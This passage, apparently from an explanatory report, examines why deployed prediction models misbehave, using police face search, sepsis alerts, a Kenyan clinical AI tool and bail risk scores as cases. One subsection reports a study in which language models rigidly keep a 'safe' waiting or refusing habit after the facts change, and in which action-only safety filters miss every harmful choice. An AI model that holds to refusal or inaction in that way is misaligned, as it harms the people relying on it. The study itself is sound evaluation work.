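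Wilding and Boffey used internal documents of the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, to reconstruct how police responded to the bias. Police chiefs learned of the Laboratory's findings in September 2024. The Council ordered a higher threshold, which according to its documents greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained about getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

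The fall shows how many leads police lost but not how many were correct. In the Laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 per cent of correct matches. If the same was true of real searches, most of the lost leads probably pointed to the wrong person. But a blurred image of the right person also gets a low score, so the higher threshold may have removed many correct matches. Police could have settled this by following up a sample of the lost leads and counting how many were correct. Without that precision figure, nobody can say whether the extra correct matches at the old threshold justified the harm to the people it wrongly flagged.

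Ministers had known of the bias since October 2024, according to a government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The public learned of it more than a year later, when the Home Office published the test in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointed nobody had told it earlier.

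The Home Office and the Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. *Summary* (2025), the Home Office's account of the test, reports that at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches where that person was in the database. In the Laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower did that well, which suggests that police used a threshold in that range.

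Police are more open about the threshold for live face recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by for people on a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police in London have used 0.64 since July 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, though police can lower the threshold without asking a judge. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5 per cent. The 0.64 threshold cannot be compared with those in the Laboratory's test, because each program has its own scale. The ten false alerts are too few to show whether some groups get more than others.

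### The position in late 2026

Officials defend the looser setting mainly by saying that people check the results. *Summary* says that a trained operator and then an investigator must check every possible match, and that police must seek other evidence before acting. The Laboratory tested only the software, so its figures do not show how many of the software's mistakes officers catch. Up to November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police questioned by mistake.

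The police inspectorate for England and Wales examined these checks in a report published on November 11, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's coverage, the inspectors found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and in a small number of cases officers had relied too heavily on a match. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the database could still be falsely matched.

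CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, gives the inspectorate's count of searches in its article *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent produced at least one possible match. That is higher than the 56 per cent recorded before the threshold was raised in 2024, so the higher threshold was almost certainly not back in use.

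Replacement software has been delayed. In December 2025 the government expected it to be in operation during 2026, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on November 4, says forces can adopt it from 2027 and describes it as "without bias". A year earlier, *Summary* made the narrower claim that the new software "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation". That wording implies that whether the software treats groups equally will again depend on the threshold police choose.

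The Home Office also plans a law that would require independent testing for bias and create a watchdog that could seek a court order against forces that break the rules. The bill was not yet before Parliament in mid-November. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked how national technical and operational standards would emerge and who would judge whether each use of the technology was acceptable. Until the government answers, the police can still choose the threshold for a search, while other people bear the consequences of false matches.

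## Why does a model that passed its tests fail in a new place?

A model's alarms can become much less reliable when it moves to a place where the condition is rarer, even if the model works as before. Precision falls with the base rate, as it does in police face search. Medical researchers usually describe a test by its sensitivity (the true positive rate) and its specificity (the share of healthy people it does not flag). Suppose a specialist clinic and a public screening programme each use a test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity on 1,000 people.

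| | Clinic (20% are ill) | Screening (1% are ill) |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 200 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged (90% of the ill) | 180 | 9 |
| People who are healthy | 800 | 990 |
| Wrongly flagged (10% of the healthy) | 80 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 180/260 = 69% | 9/108 = 8% |

The test gives the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 people in both places, so its overall accuracy doesn't show the change. Most alarms in the screening programme are false because so many of the people screened are healthy. For 69 per cent of alarms to be correct, as in the clinic, the programme would need a test with a specificity of about 99.6 per cent. A negative result is more reassuring in the programme, where only one of the 892 people cleared is ill, compared with 20 of 740 in the clinic.

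This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new place, and often they do not.

### Patients, equipment and records

A test on held-back records measures how well a model works on new cases from the same source, so it can't show the effects of distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases a model was trained or tested on and the cases it is used on.

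The people in the new place may differ from those the model was developed on. A model developed at a specialist hospital, where most tumours are advanced, might miss the small ones that a family doctor needs to find. The equipment may also differ. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses*, a review of research on kidney tumours, describes an MRI-reading model that performed worse on scans from machines not made by GE.

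Differences in recording practice are harder to notice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines a model that uses records from US veterans' hospitals to predict sudden kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose this condition from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Most patients have it measured in routine morning tests, but those who need closer watching also have it measured at other times, so the time of a test is a clue to how worried the staff are.

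To find out whether the model used this information, D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and deleted blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The model's predictions got worse. Some of the lost information was medical, since kidney function varies a little over the day. But a hospital with a different testing routine could still get worse predictions for patients who were just as ill.

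External validation, or testing a model on data from somewhere else, can reveal such problems. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that models lost up to 24 per cent of specificity in external tests, while sensitivity stayed above 85 per cent in most of them. Such a loss produces many more false alarms. If specificity fell from 90 to 70 per cent, for example, the model would flag three times as many healthy people.

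### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not where people will use the model. D'Amour and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Winkler and others, in which a model for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous before the photographs were taken. The ink is just as useful on held-back photographs from the same clinics, so a model that uses it would score well on an ordinary test. But the ink can't help the model diagnose patients whom no doctor has examined yet, because they have no ink on their skin.

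To fix this, the developer needs photographs without the ink. More photographs from the same clinics would not help. The doctors may have known things that the picture does not show, such as how fast a mole had grown, so a model would have to use the ink to get the best possible test score.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Sometimes a model could do well on the test without any shortcut, but the training data don't determine which solution it will learn. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification and compare it to having fewer equations than unknowns. If we know only that x + y = 10, then 5 and 5 fit as well as 1 and 9. Similarly, a training procedure can produce many models with almost the same test score, and chance factors such as the random numbers training starts from determine which one the developer gets.

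The researchers showed this with a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies with the same data and method, changing only the random starting point of the final stage of training. They tested the copies on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images is unlikely to explain the difference. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities on all four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed on the new camera.

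Fifteen versions of the kidney model scored similarly on the standard test, but their scores varied more when the researchers changed the times and blood tests. The same changes led two versions that differed only in their random start to change their decisions, mostly about different patients.

Underspecification can affect fairness too. The team trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. All were about equally accurate, but some were much more likely than others to rate "a nurse is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". The correlation between the gap between the two ratings for a job and the real share of women in that job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions.

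Underspecification has a different remedy from surgical ink. If the training photographs contain ink, any well-trained copy will probably learn to use it, so the developer must change the data. If the problem is underspecification, the same data and method may also produce a good copy, and the developer can look for one by training several and testing them under the conditions of use. A successful test applies only to the copy tested, so someone needs to test the model again after retraining, even if the data and method stay the same.

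### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells hospitals a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised alerts for 18 per cent of patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 who had sepsis, according to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that only 12 per cent of the alerts were correct.

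The Michigan researchers also measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. They found 0.63, well below the developer's range of 0.77 to 0.83.

Epic replied that the researchers had ignored the tuning the model required. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The team did not say that Epic had miscalculated. At least part of the gap between claimed and measured accuracy therefore came from disagreement about what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

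The first version also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on those orders can score well without giving them new information. In the Michigan study, the model identified only 7 per cent of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, built with a different method and designed for each hospital to fine-tune on its own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 visits in four US health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

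| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version was more accurate than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the second version's results still varied a lot between sites, even though every site had fine-tuned the model. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases.

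The base rate explains only part of this variation. Sepsis was rarest at MetroHealth, yet a larger share of alerts were correct there than at Michigan because the model raised far fewer false alarms. If the model's specificity at MetroHealth had matched Michigan's, only about 6 per cent of its alerts there would have been correct. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that people catch before they arrive at hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis began in the emergency department. Michigan and Oregon are specialist centres, where patients stay longer and have more complicated illnesses.

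For these results, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of a visit and had no blood count, because the model cannot give a reliable score that early without one. These patients made up 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60 to about 42 per cent.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy of the second version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals, without showing staff the scores. Its AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for Medicare's quality reports, 0.89 under the research definition it was trained on, and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. Different definitions could therefore explain much of the gap between Epic's and Michigan's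 results in 2021, though probably not all of it. Under the research definition, the AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours also varied by ward, with 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care.

The result also depends on what researchers count as one prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version without local training at three hospitals near Boston in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Using one score per hospital stay, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. For patients who developed sepsis, this method used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, so it ignored false alarms earlier in their stay. Patients without sepsis usually went home within hours, so the model had little chance to raise a false alarm.

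The researchers then checked the predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would see them. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Neither method is wrong, but a hospital needs the hourly figures to know how many alerts its staff will have to answer.

### Fairness at one hospital may not transfer to another

A developer may close the gap in error rates between groups at one hospital and find that it returns at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to detect three conditions or identify X-rays free of disease. For some models, they used training methods meant to reduce unfairness. They then tested the models on five other X-ray collections, including ones from Spain and Vietnam.

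Models that were more accurate in Boston were usually more accurate elsewhere too, but fairness was much less consistent. The study covered 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a characteristic such as age, sex or race. In five of them, models with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

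A gap between women and men can appear when a model is moved to another hospital. One model, trained on X-rays from Stanford in California, was used to identify X-rays that were free of disease, so a false positive meant telling a sick patient that they were healthy. At Stanford, this happened about equally often to women and men. When the researchers tested the model on the Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 points for men, which created a gap of about three points.

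Shortcuts may explain why this happens. Yang and colleagues found that models trained only to detect disease also contained information about patients' age, race and sex. Models with more of this information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. Suppose enlarged hearts are more common among older patients at one hospital. A model could improve its score by using a shortcut, estimating a patient's age from the X-ray. Engineers could then adjust the model until its error rates were equal across age groups. At a hospital where age and enlarged hearts are less closely related, the same adjustment might make the error rates unequal.

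A developer who can't test models at the next hospital can choose the one that encodes the least demographic information. Across 42 comparisons, this led to smaller gaps in error rates between groups elsewhere, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. But sex and age are sometimes medically relevant, so removing them can discard useful evidence. Making error rates more equal also made the models' probabilities less reliable for some groups, which is another example of the conflict between fairness measures.

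Newer evaluations of the sepsis model did check its fairness, with mixed results. Tuttle and colleagues found that the model performed similarly for men and women and across racial groups, but very differently across age groups. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of patients under 34 who did not have sepsis, compared with 32 per cent of those over 69. A hospital with mostly elderly patients would therefore get many more false alerts than one with mostly young patients.

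### Predictions that change the outcome

A model can also change the place where people use it. Under the research definition, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors order antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for infection). An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore help cause the patient to be recorded as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, because staff at their four sites could see the alerts. The rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small.

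The same process can hide serious harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give fewer dying cancer patients radiotherapy because of its unpleasant side effects. The hospital decides to keep treating those with the best predicted survival. A model trained on past patients correctly predicts that people with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

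To see why the model would still look good, suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy helps only the patients with fast-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months, slow-growing tumour | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Alive after six months, fast-growing tumour | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

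The model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will do badly. Without treatment they do even worse, so twenty more patients die within six months and the model's AUC rises.

A model that helps patients can also appear to fail. If it identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and doctors treat them successfully, fewer of them have one, and the model's predictions look worse. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it even though it was helping to prevent heart attacks.

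A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with actual outcomes, would have given a warning in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted that 40 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 20 per cent did. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the simple setting they study, a model stays calibrated after deployment only if it has made no difference to patients, either because nobody's treatment changed or because the change had no effect. A helpful model would therefore also fail the check, so someone has to find out whether patients did better or worse than predicted, and whether anything else changed at the same time.

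The proofs cover a narrow case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated everybody or nobody. They show that this kind of harm can happen, but not how often. But the researchers' simulations produced it with ordinary treatment effects, and doctors already use predicted survival to avoid over-treating some patients with lung cancer.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives another hypothetical example, involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If doctors refuse ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 per cent, more of those patients will die. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will not be able to tell from its records, because none of them will have received it.

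Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen clinicians and not to others, then compares outcomes for the two groups' patients. Such a trial measures the effect of using the model, which no test of its predictions can do.

### Language models that keep to a safe habit

For a language model, the situation can change within a single task. If a program on a company's file server is behaving oddly, it is normally safer to record the problem and wait for a person than to shut the program down. But if the program turns out to be encrypting the company's files for ransom, waiting is more dangerous than shutting it down.

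Choi and Kwon (2026), in *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, tested whether 12 language models adapt to such changes. They took 351 multiple-choice dilemmas from an existing safety test and added an update to each that made the normally safe answer harmful. Among the dilemmas that a model had first answered correctly, they counted how often it kept its old answer after the update, a failure they call brittle safety.

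On average, the models kept the harmful answer 32 per cent of the time. In ordinary common-sense questions with similar updates, they kept the outdated answer 15 per cent of the time. All 12 models did worse on the safety questions. Scores on the original test did little to predict which models would fail. In dilemmas about dividing scarce resources, every model got more than 90 per cent of the original questions right, but their failure rates after the update ranged from 14 to 90 per cent.

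Choi and Kwon asked three of the models to predict the result of the old action in cases where the models had kept it. The models correctly predicted the harm 85 per cent of the time. In written explanations of their choices, models often rejected a whole type of action regardless of the circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also often treated the update as possibly fabricated.

Such suspicion can be reasonable, because attackers feed false information to AI systems. When the researchers told seven of the models that the update was unverified, the average failure rate rose from 25 to 44 per cent. Some of the failures counted as brittleness may therefore reflect caution that a deployer would want. Telling the models to work out the best option again from the current facts reduced the rate to 20 per cent.

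Choi and Kwon also wrote 24 more realistic scenarios in which the update came from a monitor or sensor, and models from six families rarely made the mistake. This suggests that a deployer can prevent many of these failures by giving the model information from a credible source. In the same scenarios, three safety filters given only the proposed action caught none of the 24 harmful choices, because waiting for a person looks harmless by itself. A language model that was also given the current situation caught all 24, but it had exactly the facts it needed, which a real monitoring system might not.

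### Do stronger models fail less often?

In Choi and Kwon's test, larger or more capable models kept the harmful answer less often in some comparisons but not in others. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, kept it in 78 per cent of cases, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B in 38 per cent. But Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, had the lowest rate, 16 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far more capable commercial model, had a rate of 44 per cent. The four commercial models averaged about 26 per cent and the eight open ones about 36 per cent, or 30 per cent without Llama 3.1 8B.

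Very weak models seem to fail more, but above that level, how companies train their models may matter more than general ability. Much stronger models have come out since this test, which cannot show how often they fail.

In image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues found that larger models trained on far more data were more consistent but still underspecified. They compared pairs of models that differed only in their random start. On familiar kinds of photographs, pairs of standard models disagreed on about 25 per cent of the images, and pairs of larger models on about 9 per cent. On a more difficult collection of photographs of the same kinds of objects, disagreement rose to 51 per cent for the standard models and nearly tripled, to 25 per cent, for the larger ones.

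A better model can also reduce the damage from a low base rate, because higher specificity means fewer false alarms. But greater accuracy would not have helped the patients with fast-growing tumours, because the model in that example already predicted past survival rates exactly. The hospital used those predictions to decide whom to treat, when it needed to know how long each patient would live with and without radiotherapy.

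## How do the people and institutions using a model change its effects?

Good medical advice helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, gave its clinicians an AI advice tool in 2024, but they often didn't use it. Penda then redesigned the tool, called AI Consult, and researchers tested the new version in two large studies. Patients at Penda usually see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers train for three years, then complete a supervised internship, and they treat problems ranging from coughs to chest pain.

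### From a button to a background check

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes both versions of the tool. With the first, a clinician had to click a button during the visit and choose which part of the case to ask about. Penda's quality team checked 100 cases, rated 85 of the answers better than neutral and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60 per cent of visits, and they often did not act on correct advice.

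The second version, from January 2025, checks every visit automatically. The patient's record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Each time the clinician finishes a field and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still keep their original decision.

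Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. In another test version, closing a red alert counted as leaving a field, which set off a check of the unfinished notes and could produce another red alert.

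Penda also had to avoid alert fatigue, in which people who see too many unhelpful warnings begin to ignore all of them. AI Consult's prompt defines the alert colours with written descriptions and examples rather than numerical thresholds. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Gaps in the patient's history also triggered red alerts at first. These alerts were medically reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to drastically change how they took notes, so Penda made the criteria more lenient. It also had to stop the tool from requesting children's blood pressure, which its clinics do not routinely measure, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025).

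Penda also considered speed, preferring GPT-4o to slower "reasoning" models that might have handled difficult cases better, because advice that arrives after a decision is of little use.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Between January 30 and April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in a hidden mode that recorded the alerts they would have seen. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. (The published total is 39,849, but the two groups in the paper add up to 39,579, apparently because somebody swapped two digits.)

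In the first month, the alerts had little effect. Clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about the same as clinicians who could not see the alerts. Penda then started what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, and each clinician learned their own rate of unresolved red alerts and how it compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent among those without it.

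A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. During the first month, the reductions were 6 and 4 per cent, small enough to be due to chance. Coaching probably explains part of the improvement, but Penda also corrected the alerts and sped up the software during that month, so the separate effect of each change is unknown.

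Errors were common even with the tool. Korom and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that the share of visits with such an error fell from about 57 to 49 per cent. Clinicians with the tool typically spent 16 minutes on each visit, compared with 13 for those without it.

The doctors on the panel judged written records and never saw the patients. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote 600 characters of notes per visit, while those without it wrote 490, and a fuller note can make the same treatment look better justified. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only somewhat more often than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees helped write it.

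### Did patients do better?

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Consult's effect on patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had no part in the analysis, but three of the researchers worked for Penda.

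The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Staff phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Kenyan family doctors then judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 per cent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 per cent). After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool. The range of uncertainty is from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher, so the trial does not establish a benefit or a harm.

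The adjustment probably reverses the direction of the result because the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the patients seen with the tool but only 9 per cent of those seen without it. If treatment failed more often at clinics like that one, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it is. News reports could give opposite impressions of the result. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw failure rates, which are slightly higher with the tool. Both say the difference was not statistically significant.

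The two studies measured many other things, and the choice of measure changes the verdict on the tool.

| Measure | Study | Result with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors, judged from records | Korom and colleagues | 16% fewer |
| Treatment errors, judged from records | Korom and colleagues | 13% fewer |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days | Korom and colleagues | 3.8%, against 4.3% without it (not significant) |
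| Appropriate treatment plan, judged from records | Agweyu and colleagues | Odds of a better rating 71% higher |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | Agweyu and colleagues | 2.2%, against 2.0% without it (not significant) |
| Death or admission to hospital | Agweyu and colleagues | 14 patients, against 17 without it (not significant) |
| Correct antibiotic use for fever | Agweyu and colleagues | 42%, against 46% without it (not significant) |
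| Spending on antibiotics | Agweyu and colleagues | $0.15 less per patient |

A manager who wants better records and lower drug costs has good reason to use the tool, since running the model cost about 4 cents per patient. It is still unclear whether the tool makes patients healthier. The trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2 to 1 per cent. Its result makes a benefit that large unlikely, but a smaller one is still possible. Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

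Better decisions may have little effect on patients because many illnesses seen in clinics get better without treatment. Two features of the trial could also have hidden a benefit. Clinicians received no extra incentives to use the tool, although the earlier study had found the clearest effects after active coaching. The trial also began only four days after that study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult.

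Asking patients can also mislead. In the first study, 12.3 per cent of patients who had received only appropriate medicines sought more care elsewhere, compared with 7.9 per cent of those who had received inappropriate ones. Some patients may have been content because they got the prescription they wanted. A clinic that tried to minimise visits elsewhere could therefore favour needless antibiotics, making the same kind of mistake as a developer who chooses a bad training target.

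### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

People can misuse a model's advice by rejecting it when it is right or accepting it when it is wrong. Accepting it too readily is called over-reliance or automation bias. Suppose a model is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a clinician working alone is right in 80. She will get 90 right if she always follows the model, but still only 80 if she follows it only when she already agrees. To do better than the model, she has to correct more of its mistakes than she adds by overruling it when it is right.

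Agweyu and colleagues asked their panel of doctors to examine 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought 716 of these choices were unjustified.

These figures suggest that the main problem was clinicians neglecting good advice. The panel rated the advice neutral or worse in at most 82 of the 716 unjustified choices, so at least 634 involved good advice. Clinicians fully followed advice only 195 times, so in at least 439 cases they made an unjustified choice after disregarding some or all of a good suggestion.

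Neglecting an alert can have serious consequences. During the first month of the earlier study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit when the tool issued several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the pop-ups did not yet appear reliably.

Over-reliance is harder to find in records of red alerts, since a red alert appears only when the model flags a problem. It is more likely when a clinician takes a green tick as proof that a plan is right. Korom and colleagues found that the panel of doctors identified a treatment error in 34 per cent of visits whose last treatment check was green, compared with 68 per cent when it was red. The colours were therefore informative, but a green tick did not rule out an error. In one case, a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and the tool suggested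 no safer alternative.

Long use of a tool could also make clinicians less able to work without it. Agweyu and colleagues raise this concern and cite a 2025 observational study by Budzyń and others of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Korom and colleagues saw signs of the opposite. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent, while it stayed at 45 to 50 per cent among the others. They think clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes, although some may only have learned to write notes that passed the check. Researchers could find out by testing the clinicians without the tool, as the closed-book exam did with students in Turkey.

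### Judges who receive risk scores

Judges in Kentucky use a model's risk scores when they set bail, the conditions on which a defendant can leave jail before trial, but they can reject the model's advice. The state has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to a Minneapolis Fed article on bail decisions.

The economist Albright separated the effect of a prediction from the effect of a recommendation. Judges in Kentucky were already receiving information about each defendant's predicted risk. In June 2011 they also began receiving recommendations, while the predictions stayed the same. The recommendation was lenient for defendants who scored on the lower-risk side of a cut-off. Albright compared decisions before and after that date, on each side of the cut-off.

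Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail by 50 per cent, even though they gave judges no information about risk that the judges didn't already have. Albright proposes that following a recommendation makes a visible mistake less damaging to the judge. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the official tool recommended it. An institution can therefore change what people do with a model by adding a line of advice to the same score.

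Judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. The Intercept (2020) similarly reports that judges were more likely to override a "moderate risk" score and require cash bail if the defendant was Black. The researcher Megan Stevenson told the publication that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants.

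An auditor who tested only the scores would miss this disparity, because it arises after the model produces them. The disparity does not prove that individual judges were prejudiced. Judges know facts about a case that the score leaves out, and those in areas with more Black defendants may follow recommendations less often for everyone. Whatever the reason for the disparity, defendants who have to find cash for bail are worse off.

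Judges across the state often did not follow the new policy. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by only 4. The Intercept reports that more than half of the early improvement had disappeared by the start of 2016. The 4-point rise is compatible with Albright's much larger figure, because hers is a relative change in one type of bail decision, and some defendants who received lenient bail would otherwise have paid to get out.

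It is hard to say how many of these overrides were mistakes. Researchers can observe whether a released person commits a crime or misses a hearing, but not whether someone jailed against the tool's recommendation would have done so.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to address biased scores and careless use before it let a model affect anyone. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to decide which welfare applications deserved investigation. Caseworkers had been making that choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing.

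Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. An algorithm that the national government used to look for child-benefit fraud had been part of a scandal in which officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over it in 2021. By contrast, Rotterdam and the French social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that they had never tested their models for bias (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*).

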